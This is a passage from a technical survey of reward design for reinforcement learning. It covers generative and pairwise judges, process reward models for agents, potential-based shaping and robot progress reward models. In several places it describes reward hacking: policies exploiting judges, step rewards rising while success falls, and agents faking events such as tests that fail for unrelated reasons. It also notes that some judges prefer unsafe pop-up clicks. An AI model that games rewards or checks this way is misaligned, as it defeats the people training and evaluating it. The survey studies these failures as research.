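A verdict on two responses isn't yet a reward for each of eight. RRM's developers match every response in a group with four random opponents, which makes 32 comparisons per prompt, and convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the ratings of two responses, the expected chance that $a$ wins is

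$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance. The ratings then serve as rewards. With this method, the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions without any reference answers, and its accuracy on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions rose steadily.

Relative ratings can reward wrong answers, a drawback the results don't address. If all eight answers are wrong, a checker gives each a 0 and the policy learns nothing. RRM can't rate answers as tied, so some wrong answers will usually get higher ratings than others, and training will reinforce whichever ones look most convincing.

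### What large developers have adopted

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a series of large open-weight models, describes replacing scalar reward models with a generative one guided by rubrics for tasks that are hard to check. Rules and test cases still grade the tasks that are easy to check. The policy itself acts as the generative judge, and reinforcement learning trains it both to produce good responses and to judge them well. The report says this arrangement gives "highly robust scoring" and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, but its description of the judge includes no figures for either claim.

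Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K2 in 2025. For open-ended prompts, the model compared pairs of its own responses using rubrics for the assistant's core values, rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and human-written rubrics for particular kinds of request. Moonshot first trained the model to judge using preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the judge with new rollouts on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that improvements in judgement would carry over to tasks without them.

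*Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends generative judges from conversation to agents that write code, search the web, or produce documents and other artifacts. When a task has a checkable result, the judge's score supplements that result. For example, a program can test whether an agent's code works, and the judge then grades qualities such as the level of detail, the look of a web page, or how closely the agent followed instructions. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different contexts so that the policy can't overfit to a single one.

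Neither company seems to regard generative judges as a replacement for checkers. This fits the benchmark results, where judges were least reliable on some tasks that a program can grade exactly.

### When the policy grades its own work

Using the policy as the judge avoids training a separate model. The judge also improves along with the policy, which helps keep it from falling behind as a fixed reward model can. But the judge then has the same gaps in its knowledge as the policy. If the policy has learned a wrong drug dose, it will write that dose and then score it as correct.

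Liu and colleagues' results show how much a judge's own knowledge can limit it. They tested DeepSeek-GRM on tasks with checkable answers, with and without the correct answer in its prompt:

| Judge | All checkable tasks | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| One critique | 59.8% | 50.1% |
| 32 votes | 60.4% | 49.9% |
| 32 votes with the filter | 63.2% | 50.8% |
| One critique, correct answer provided | 91.6% | 86.6% |

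Voting averages out occasional errors, but it can't supply a fact that all the critiques lack. DeepSeek-GRM was grading other models' responses here. A policy that grades its own responses would presumably do no better, because whatever misled it while writing could mislead it again while judging.

A second concern is *self-preference*, meaning that a judge rates text higher because it resembles the judge's own. If a policy judging its own responses adds the same undeserved 0.2 to each one, GRPO subtracts the group's mean and the bonus disappears, though it would still distort a comparison with another model's responses. An uneven bonus is more harmful. A judge that gave a larger bonus to the responses most typical of the policy would strengthen the policy's existing habits during training and make good but unusual answers rarer. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot reports a measurement of this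 effect in the description of its judge. An independent panel could measure it by grading the same rollouts throughout training, as researchers have done to detect the exploitation of rubric judges.

Moonshot's decision to train its judge on checkable tasks has some indirect support. When Liu and colleagues removed the mathematics comparisons from DeepSeek-GRM's training data, its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 70.4% on hard chat comparisons and from 88.0% to 85.3% on safety, though it rose by two points on ordinary chat. Training on problems with known answers can evidently improve judgement on some problems without them. The result doesn't establish that such training removes a policy's bias towards its own work, since DeepSeek-GRM was a separate judge.

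Using several rubrics is a weaker safeguard against shared errors. This makes the wording of any one rubric harder for a policy to exploit, but if the same model applies them all, a false belief in that model can affect every score.

The problem gets worse when the policy also writes the criteria. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model writes a rubric, then an answer, and earns a reward for meeting its own rubric. Because the model could collect this reward easily by writing a few trivial criteria, the paper adds a second reward for meeting a reference rubric from an outside dataset. Answers are expected to satisfy both rubrics only if the model's own rubric is reasonably good.

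DeepSeek replies that the model's reasoning ability makes its judging robust. This is probably true for mistakes the model can find by thinking again. It is less convincing when the judge lacks facts and needs outside information, such as human annotations, reference answers or the output of the code it is grading.

### Correct verdicts with bad reasoning

DeepSeek-GRM and RRM learned from whether their verdicts were right. With only two responses to choose from, a judge can be right by luck, or because it picked the longer response and that one happened to be better. The update then reinforces everything in the critique, including false statements. A judge can also pick a winner first and then write criteria that all favour it.

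A judge's critique and its verdict can be only loosely connected, as one of Liu and colleagues' cases shows. A user complains that an assistant's "real-time" cryptocurrency prices are wrong. In the first response, the assistant admits that it has no access to live data; in the second, it lists new prices. DeepSeek-GRM preferred the first response, but in its critique it credited the second with accurate prices, which it had no way to check. Liu and colleagues count the verdict as an error because the benchmark's label favours the second response, though a reader might well think the verdict was right and the critique wrong.

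Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, measured this problem and trained a judge to reduce it. The judge writes a list of criteria, marks each one as a win for response A, a win for response B, or a tie, and then gives an overall verdict. They compared ordinary training, which rewards only the verdict, with their method, STEP-GRM, which adds two signals about the intermediate steps.

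The first signal comes from a small separate model, the *probe*. The probe receives the prompt, the two responses and a single criterion, and predicts A, B or a tie. It never receives the judge's other criteria or overall verdict, and it stays fixed during training, so its predictions can't drift towards the judge's verdicts. If the judge writes $m$ criteria and the probe agrees with the judge on $k$ of them, the judge's reward is $k/m$.

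The total reward is this share, plus 1 for a correct overall verdict and 0.2 for the right format. Say a judge writes four criteria, chooses A on all of them, and correctly picks A overall. If the probe's answers are A, B, tie and A, the judge gets 0.5 for its criteria and 1.7 in total. If all four of its answers had matched the probe's and its verdict were the same, it would get 2.2.

Agreement with the probe says nothing about whether a criterion is worth asking about. The second signal therefore uses a reference rubric. After the judge has written its evaluation without this rubric, the same model computes how likely each token would have been with the rubric in its prompt. The difference in log-probability, $\Delta_t$, sets a weight for that token:

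$$g_t = \sigma(5\Delta_t)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A token that becomes more likely with the rubric, with $\Delta_t = 0.2$, gets a weight of 0.73, and one with $\Delta_t = -0.2$ gets 0.27. This extra training term thus concentrates on the parts of the evaluation that the rubric supports. The finished judge needs neither the rubric nor the probe.

Chen and colleagues tested the judges on comparisons for which people had written detailed feedback:

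| Training | Correct overall verdicts | Match with human criteria | Correct decisions on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.75% | 30.18 | 58.62% |
| Plus reward for the verdict | 74.93% | 27.43 | 54.28% |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.56% | 32.47 | 56.45% |
| STEP-GRM without the reference rubric | 76.15% | 28.76 | 63.37% |
| STEP-GRM | 76.68% | 35.25 | 65.75% |

Rewarding only the verdict improved the verdicts but worsened the reasoning. Adding the two extra signals improved both. The probe mainly improved the decisions on single criteria, and the reference rubric mainly improved the choice of criteria. The language model Qwen3.5-Plus converted the human feedback into reference evaluations and computed the two measures of reasoning, so the reasoning results depend partly on its judgement.

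The probe can be small, but it needs training for its narrow task. A 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 79.7% on two standard benchmarks with a trained probe of the same size, and doubling the probe's size made no difference. The judge reached only 78.9% with an untrained 32-billion-parameter probe. Training on verdicts alone gave 78.3%, so the whole method improves benchmark accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

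A judge's reasoning matters during training, even though only its verdict or score becomes the policy's reward. For a fixed set of responses, it is reasonable to care only whether the verdict is right. But a policy in training keeps changing, and a judge that picks the right winner because it is longer will start to fail once the policy learns to write at length. Results on RM-Bench, which tests whether style sways a judge, suggest that this weakness is real. A scalar model with 27 billion parameters beat the 8-billion-parameter STEP-GRM on RewardBench, 93.8% to 87.2%, but lost on RM-Bench, 67.3% to 75.7%.

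Chen and colleagues also used their judge to choose training examples for a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The policy's average score on two tests of open-ended responses rose from 40.3 to 48.8, compared with 47.1 when the scalar model chose the examples. They didn't repeat this with a judge trained only on verdicts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better reasoning.

The probe learned from evaluations written by a larger language model, so if that model misapplies a criterion, the probe may repeat the error. *EnGRICH* (2026) starts from human critiques instead. It uses them to train a model that proposes the points a good critique should cover, including for comparisons labeled only with a preferred answer. The judge is rewarded for covering these points. It also receives them as hints when all its attempts at a comparison fail, because GRPO would otherwise learn nothing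 from those attempts. The method improved results on seven benchmarks with both base models tested.

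## Rewards for steps and stages in language-model agents

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so an agent that makes fifty tool calls and then gets the answer wrong is penalised for all fifty, including the search that found the right document. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes the same problem in a case where one wrong call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct calls after it.

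A *process reward* scores an intermediate step, so it can separate useful tool calls from useless ones. It is hard to work out what each step was worth. A policy can also learn to exploit step scores, as it can with any other reward.

### Where step scores come from

People can label steps by hand. PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step mathematics solutions, has 712,000 such labels on 98,000 solutions.

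A cheaper method is to have the model continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 32 to 128 continuations per step, with more for harder problems. The simplest labelling rule accepts a step if any continuation succeeds, but this lets through bad steps because models often recover from mistakes. GenPRM instead divides the success rate after the step by the rate before it, and accepts the step if the ratio is at least 0.8. A step that cuts the success rate from 60% to 30% has a ratio of 0.5 and is rejected.

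Restarting is harder for agents. *ARBOR* (2026) points out that a search agent would have to return to an earlier state and run new searches each time. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that buys a non-refundable plane ticket.

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these restarts. It trains a model to estimate the chance of success after each action, and uses later estimates to correct earlier ones. If the estimate is 0.3 after one click and 0.7 after the next, the 0.3 was probably too low. The actual outcome sets the estimate at the last step.

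Another option is to compare successful and failed rollouts. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, add this bonus to the outcome reward at each step:

$$\lambda \cdot \text{clip}\left(\log \frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)}\right)$$

Here $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the frequencies of a state-action pair at that step in successful and failed rollouts. A pair that appears in 6% of successes and 2% of failures gets a bonus of $\lambda \log 3$, or about $1.1\lambda$, unless clipping reduces it. Tsao and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments with counted frequencies, a policy that maximises the combined reward also maximises the outcome reward. In their experiments, which used robots, the bonus roughly doubled the speed of fine-tuning a large pretrained policy. Language agents seldom reach the same state twice, so they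 would need a classifier that generalises across similar states, like the one Tsao and colleagues use for robots.

### Judges that reason about each step

In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues aimed to reduce the number of human labels with ThinkPRM, a judge that writes out its reasoning before it marks each step. In one example, a solution includes the claim that cutting a small cube from the corner of a block leaves the surface area unchanged. The judge reasons that the cut removes three faces and exposes three new ones, and marks the step correct.

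Reasoning models didn't check solutions reliably without fine-tuning. Changing a few words in the instructions moved their F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, by up to 3 or 4 points. Some models solved the problem themselves instead of checking the given solution, and others looped until they ran out of tokens. Khalifa and colleagues fixed much of this by fine-tuning on 1,000 chains of reasoning whose verdicts matched the human labels. The resulting model, ThinkPRM, used only about 8,000 labels but beat an ordinary step classifier trained on all 712,000 by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution.

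GenPRM also reasons about each step, but it writes and runs a program to check the step too. Its training set excludes every solution on which the labels from continuations disagreed with another model's verdicts, which removed about 51% of the data. With several samples per step, the 7-billion-parameter version beat a 72-billion-parameter classifier on ProcessBench.

These results show that the judges can find errors and help choose between solutions, but not that the judges remain accurate when a policy trains against them.

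### Promise, progress and checklists

A step in a mathematical solution is usually right or wrong, but an agent can recover from a wrong action, for example by pressing the back button after clicking the wrong link. In AgentPRM, Xi and colleagues therefore score an action by its *promise*, the estimated chance of eventual success, and by its *progress*, the change in that chance since the previous action. If the promise estimates were perfect, subtracting one from the next would give the progress, but small errors can hide a change. If the true chances are 0.50 and 0.60 and the model predicts 0.55 for both, each estimate is off by only 0.05, but the estimated progress is zero. AgentPRM's training therefore penalises errors in the changes as well as in the estimates.

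Xi and colleagues used the model to guide a search that keeps the eight best partial rollouts and tries eight continuations of each. These are the results with Qwen2.5-3B:

| Scoring model | WebShop (online shopping) | BabyAI (grid world) | TextCraft (crafting game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on outcomes | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

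Web-Shepherd is easier to inspect. It turns an instruction into a checklist of subgoals, then writes feedback on each proposed action and judges every subgoal as done, in progress or not done. The score is

$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_l(\text{done}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{in progress})\right]$$

where $L$ is the number of subgoals. Say an agent has to find a lamp, filter by price, choose a colour and add the lamp to the basket. If it has certainly found lamps, and the filter has a 0.2 chance of being done and a 0.6 chance of being in progress, the score is $(1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375$.

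Kim and colleagues trained Web-Shepherd on 40,000 pairs of better and worse actions and tested whether it ranked a human-approved action above four alternatives at *every* step of a task. The 8-billion-parameter version did so on 85% of tasks from the WebArena benchmark, compared with 15% for GPT-4o with a checklist. That test set has only 69 examples, but the gap was also large on the much bigger Mind2Web set, at 51–61% against 5–12%. With Web-Shepherd as the scorer guiding its search, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 34.55% of tasks on WebArena-lite, 10.9 points more than with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, at about a tenth of the cost.

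### Paying for progress without rewarding delay

A checklist score measures the agent's progress. It is reasonable to use this score to compare several actions from the same point, but giving it as a reward at every step can encourage delay. For example, the simulated robot could get more reward by holding a drawer 80% open than by finishing.

Suppose an agent's progress estimates are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, because it undoes some of its work and then repeats it. Another agent undoes nothing, so its estimates are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.

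| Reward at each step | Direct route | Route with a step back |
|---|---|---|
| New estimate | 0.4 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.2 | 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1 = 3.4 |
| Change in the estimate | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1 | 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1 |

An agent rewarded with the estimate itself gains another 1.2 for each extra loop. If the reward is instead the change in the estimate, the agent loses as much by stepping back as it later gains by repeating the work, so its total reward is 1 however many times it loops.

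*Potential-based shaping* generalises this. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any estimate of how good a state is, called its potential. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When these rewards are added up over a rollout with the usual discounting, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

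The factor $\gamma$ matters when the agent discounts later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent rewarded by plain differences would gain 0.4 for moving from 0.4 to 0.8 and lose only 0.36, after discounting, for returning, so it could increase its discounted total reward by going back and forth.

If the potential is zero at every ending, the extra rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no policy can affect, so they don't change the ranking of policies. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that shaping of this form preserves the best policy, and traced some well-known bugs to shaping rewards without it.

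Adding the differences between estimates to the reward can make training favour a worse policy unless the final estimate is deducted at the end of each rollout. With $\gamma = 1$, an outcome reward of 1 for success, and estimates that start at 0 and reach 1 on success, policy A might succeed half the time and otherwise end at an estimate of 0, while policy B succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise ends at 0.8. With the differences added, A averages $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and B averages $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 1.28$, so training would favour B. Deducting the final estimate restores the averages to 0.5 and 0.4.

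With that deduction, however, the shaping total is the same for every rollout of one prompt. Adding this total to each rollout's single reward therefore has no effect under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward. Shaping helps only if the algorithm gives different steps different credit.

A process reward model that gives a reward of 0.1 for every correct-looking step isn't rewarding changes in a potential, and a policy can get more reward by adding correct but useless steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore overstates the connection when it calls process reward models a direct application of potential-based shaping.

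### Reward machines and rubrics for steps

When a task has clear stages, a *reward machine* can track them. This is a small automaton with a list of stages, the events that move the agent from one stage to another, and a reward for each move. One for a bug-fixing agent might look like this:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A test reproduces the bug | Reproduced | 0.2 |
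| Reproduced | That test now passes | Repaired | 0.3 |
| Repaired | That test fails again | Reproduced | −0.3 |
| Repaired | The full test suite passes | Finished | 0.5 |

An agent that runs the first test ten times earns the reward only once, because the machine has already left its start state. Without the negative reward, the agent could earn 0.3 repeatedly by breaking and repairing the same line, which is the same problem as in shaping.

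The machine supplies the memory that an ordinary Markov reward lacks, but someone has to define the stages and write a program that detects each event. The agent might fake an event, for example by writing a test that fails for an unrelated reason. An agent that fixes the bug without first reproducing it would get no reward under this table, so the designer would need to add another route to the reward.

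Detecting events such as "found relevant evidence" usually requires a judge. In *HaPRL* (2026), an agent searches through images and a judge grades five aspects of its work. For a general search, the evidence counts for 30%, progress for 25%, following the right target for 20%, tool use for 15% and clear communication for 10%. The progress score penalises repeated crops of the same image. A separate program computes the weighted total, so a badly formed answer from the judge can't set the reward directly. ARBOR keeps a store of reusable rubrics for search agents. The ARBOR paper describes them as most useful when every rollout in a group has the same outcome, so the final reward can't distinguish the rollouts.

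In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) measured this benefit for a single intermediate step, the rewriting of a user's question as a search query. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, which the team turned into a rubric with four criteria. The training reward combined the rubric score with a graded measure of the search results. Rewards varied, and so gave GRPO something to learn from, within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward. The share of answers found in the top three results improved by up to 6%. The increase in groups with varying rewards overstates how many failures became informative, because all rewrites failed in only 18% of groups under the pass-or-fail reward. In most of the other groups without varying rewards, every rewrite probably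 succeeded.

### What step rewards add for search agents

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, apply the idea of shaping to agents that search documents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting policy computes how likely it would be to write the known correct answer. Let $d_k$ be the negative average log-probability of that answer after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. The next call earns

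$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Halving the gap gives a reward of 0.69, whether it falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. These rewards also telescope, so redundant calls can't raise the total. However, a search may only list links, with the evidence appearing when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore gives each call a share of the progress made over the next two calls, but the rewards then no longer telescope exactly.

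On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions with a fixed document collection, these were the accuracies:

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.4% | 36.4% | 42.6% |

Weighting step rewards too heavily removed the benefit. The smaller model scored 31.1% with the largest weight on step rewards and 28.9% when each call received credit from too far ahead. Most of these results come from single training runs, so small differences mean little, but the gain of about 6 points at both model sizes is more convincing.

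But in a broader comparison, *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) used the same code and data to train search agents with an outcome reward and with three methods that assign credit to steps. The outcome reward had the best average accuracy in three of five settings. IGPO, one of the step-level methods, uses nearly the same signal as TRACE. It scored 49.1% with Qwen3-8B, against 49.5% for the outcome reward, but 29.7% against 45.5% with a weaker base model. Zhao, Ding and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's probabilities were too noisy to measure progress.

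IGPO also encouraged excessive searching. In a separate analysis, its agent averaged 3.0 searches per question and 40% of the documents it retrieved were repeats, compared with 2.0 searches and 4% for the outcome-trained agent. The IGPO agent still answered slightly more of those questions correctly.

Task length probably explains part of the disagreement. The agents in this comparison could make at most four tool calls by default, while TRACE allowed sixty. With only a few calls, the credit from an outcome reward is divided among fewer steps. The document collection mattered more than the choice of reward. A standard Wikipedia collection lacked evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, and adding the missing documents improved accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

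### Step rewards can be hacked too

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts several reasons given in the original January 2025 report: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a learned model for grading steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained.

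Defining a step is easier for agents, since each tool call is a natural unit. Scoring a step by how much it changes the chance of success also avoids having to judge whether a click was "correct". However, a policy can still hack the step reward. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), a policy trained against a step model built from 10,000 rollouts kept earning higher step rewards while its success rate peaked and then fell. The paper attributes this to having too few rollouts and to the policy drifting away from the behaviour that the step model had learned to grade. Its method trains a new policy in each round, so the step model can learn from more recent behaviour.

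How an algorithm combines step scores can also create a loophole. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a version that subtracted the group's average step reward at every step. This penalised longer solutions more heavily, so the policy learned to put everything into one step, which defeated the purpose of grading steps. The paper instead values a solution by its lowest-scoring step. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher total than one with 0.7 and 0.7, but a lower minimum, so it is valued less. The paper also adds a checker's reward for the final answer. A run with doubled step rewards still collapsed at training step 365, so neither measure is a complete fix.

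Later methods mostly keep the outcome reward and supplement it with step scores. Tsao and colleagues keep updating their classifier on new rollouts, while Tao and colleagues don't train a reward model. TRACE uses a frozen model, which can't drift, but the method needs a short, known answer. An agent might also raise its score by writing many candidate answers in its notes, if the frozen model's input includes those notes.

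### How well models judge single steps

*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests general-purpose models as judges of single steps. It has 1,136 pairs of responses, each with one better and one worse, covering web and phone use, driving, household tasks, Minecraft and travel planning. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Perception | Planning | Safety | Average |
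|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.4% | 69.6% | 37.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 73.2% | 39.2% | 61.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.3% | 71.2% | 22.4% | 57.9% |

The safety scores are below chance. Part of that category uses pop-ups that try to trick an agent into an unsafe click, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the safe response in only 15% of those pairs. A step reward from such a judge would often reinforce the unsafe action. However, Men and colleagues had removed pairs that were easy for three smaller models, which lowers the scores. All these models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

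A specialised judge may fail on tasks it wasn't trained on. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate progress in five text environments and measured their error on a scale where 0 is a perfect correlation with true progress and 0.707 is no correlation. A model trained on online shopping had an error of 0.242 on shopping tasks but 0.707 on household tasks. On average, the trained models' error rose by 138% in new environments. Shen and colleagues instead have a language model list the objects in the current state and their properties, then compare them with the goal. This method needs no reward training, and its error was 8% lower than a prompted judge's. When used for planning, it raised success on the household tasks by 21.64 points over an agent that acted without planning, though some of that gain presumably came from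 planning itself.

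## Progress rewards for robots

A physical robot has only camera images and readings from its own joints, so a reward function can't look up how far a drawer is open, as it can in a simulator. Developers usually add equipment for one task, like the extra camera and red tape on the plastic drawers, or have a person watch every attempt and mark it a success or failure. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) argue that this need for human involvement has severely limited reinforcement learning on real robots.

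A *progress reward model* estimates how far the robot has got with the task, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, using only images and a written instruction. Recent ones start from a vision-language model, which already recognises drawers, cups and towels.

### From a vision-language model to a grader

The simplest method is to show the model some images and ask it for a percentage. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressLM*, tested 14 vision-language models this way. Each model received a demonstration of a task, either as key images or written steps, and a single image from partway through. It had to estimate the progress in that image, or decline if the image didn't fit the demonstration.

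Many models kept giving the same few answers, such as 0%, 50% or 100%. A reward limited to such values can't reflect a robot's progress from 55% to 65%. Most models also gave a score when they should have declined. Written demonstrations were harder for the models than images. In one task, the robot handles a pot lid in both the first and fourth steps. To tell these steps apart, the model has to work out from the steps in between whether the robot has already taken out the pumpkin.

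Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to find the closest step in the demonstration and then judge whether the image came before or after it. With image demonstrations, training raised the model's rank correlation with true progress from 0.33 to 0.90, where 1 means that it put every moment in the right order. GPT-5 scored 0.89. Prompting the untrained model to follow the same two steps lowered its score slightly, to 0.31.

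A trained model can output its score as text, as RoboReward does. Some developers instead add a small output layer that converts the model's internal representation into a number, partly to avoid the clustering of text scores around round values.

### Two measures and what they miss

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between predicted progress $\hat{p}_i$ and true progress $p_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{p}_i - p_i|$$

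*Rank correlation with time*, often called value-order correlation, measures how closely the order of a video's frames by predicted progress matches their chronological order. It is 1 if the predictions rise throughout and −1 if they fall throughout. Some papers use the predicted values instead of their ranks. The measure needs no progress labels, but it assumes that progress always rises.

Suppose a robot lifts a fork towards a box and then drops it on the floor:

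| | Progress in five successive frames | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| True progress | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0 | – | – |
| Model that follows the clock | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Model that is always right | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

When frames are ranked by time, the model that reports success after the drop gets a perfect correlation, and the correct model gets 0.21. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore rank the frames by labelled progress instead. This handles cases where progress falls, but a rank correlation still ignores the size of the predictions, so a model whose predictions never exceed 0.1 can score 1.

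Mean absolute error detects the clock-following model but can miss other faults. In a 32-frame video, a completely false report of success in the last frame adds only 0.03 to the error, even though that frame may determine the reward. The measure also doesn't distinguish steady errors from erratic ones. A model that is always 0.1 too high still gets every change between frames right, and potential-based shaping rewards those changes. A model that alternates between 0.05 too high and 0.05 too low has half the error but adds a false gain or loss of 0.1 at every step.

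### RoboReward: one score for a finished attempt

Lee and colleagues first tested which kind of score a robot learns from best. For three simulated tasks, they trained vision-language models to predict binary success, progress on a continuous scale, or progress in five levels. Robot policies trained on either progress score improved nearly as fast as those trained on the simulator's true success signal. Policies trained on predicted binary success did significantly worse. Lee and colleagues chose the five levels because people can label them more consistently than a continuous scale.

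The resulting model, RoboReward, grades only the final state of an attempt, from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, and a 2 means a small but insufficient change. A 3 means good progress with a major requirement or several requirements unmet, a 4 means one minor requirement is unmet, and a 5 means all requirements are met.

Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the team created failure examples from existing videos. One method changes the instruction paired with a video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". The other method cuts the video short but keeps the original instruction. Without these artificial failures, the error of the 4-billion-parameter version rose from 0.845 to 1.450 levels.

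RoboRewardBench, the accompanying test, has 2,831 examples from 14 kinds of robot, and a person checked the score of each one. The team ran 22 models on it. One part, RoboArena, consists of real attempts that human evaluators had scored. These are the mean absolute errors, in levels, for some of the models:

| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
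| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before RoboReward training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The RoboArena column is probably the fairer comparison. GPT-5 mini helped write the artificial failures and check their scores, and RoboReward was trained on labels made the same way, so the rest of the benchmark may favour both models. On RoboArena, RoboReward 8B still has the lowest error, but its lead over its base model shrinks from 0.227 to 0.079.

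Some of the mistakes would be obvious to a person. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained on robot data, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but gave 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer. When the task was to put a toy monkey on a towel, it gave 5 to a robot still holding the monkey in the air.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on stored videos predicts how well a robot learns. In simulation they trained policies with several versions of a reward model, and accuracy correlated with the policies' final performance at 0.83. They then trained a real arm on two tasks and measured its success over 20 trials:

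| Reward used in training | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

This is good evidence that accuracy matters, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is a precise guide. Most of the versions in the simulation were the same model at different stages of training, and the tests on the real arm covered only two reward models.

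### Robometer: learning from failed attempts

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, March 2026) introduced Robometer, which scores every frame of an attempt instead of only the finished attempt. Its training data contains over a million rollouts from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people, and includes many failures.

Robometer starts from a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model and reads an instruction with one or two videos. After each frame of the first video, it estimates progress and the probability of success using only the frames so far, so it can score an attempt while it is still under way. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

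- The *progress loss* applies to videos with progress labels. Frame $t$ of a successful video with $T$ frames has the target $t/T$. The model spreads its probability over ten levels of progress, and the loss is large if it puts little probability near the target. The average over the levels is the reported progress.
- The *success loss* trains the model to predict 1 for the last frame of a successful video and 0 for the earlier ones.
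- The *comparison loss* applies to two videos and one instruction. If the model gives probability $q$ to the video that did better, the loss is $-\log q$. This is 0.22 for $q = 0.8$ and 1.61 for $q = 0.2$.

The comparison loss lets Robometer learn from failed attempts that have no progress labels. Suppose a robot lifts a cup, drops it and pushes it around the table. Labelling the progress in each frame would take time and judgement, and the formula $t/T$ would wrongly give the last frame a progress of 1. The comparison loss only requires knowing that this attempt failed and another attempt at the same instruction succeeded, because the successful one is then the better of the two. Since the failed video has no target for the progress loss, it improves the progress estimates only indirectly, by changing the network that all three outputs share.

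Liang and colleagues also make pairs from successes alone. They may show two videos of different tasks with the instruction for one of them, and set the other video's progress to 0. They may also rewind a video. For example, after frames 1 to 6 of a drawer opening, the model is shown frames 5, 4 and 3, so the drawer appears to close again and the progress targets fall. Rewinding can produce as many artificial failures as needed, but as Wang and colleagues point out, the result can be physically impossible, since a falling cup doesn't move like a lifted cup in reverse.

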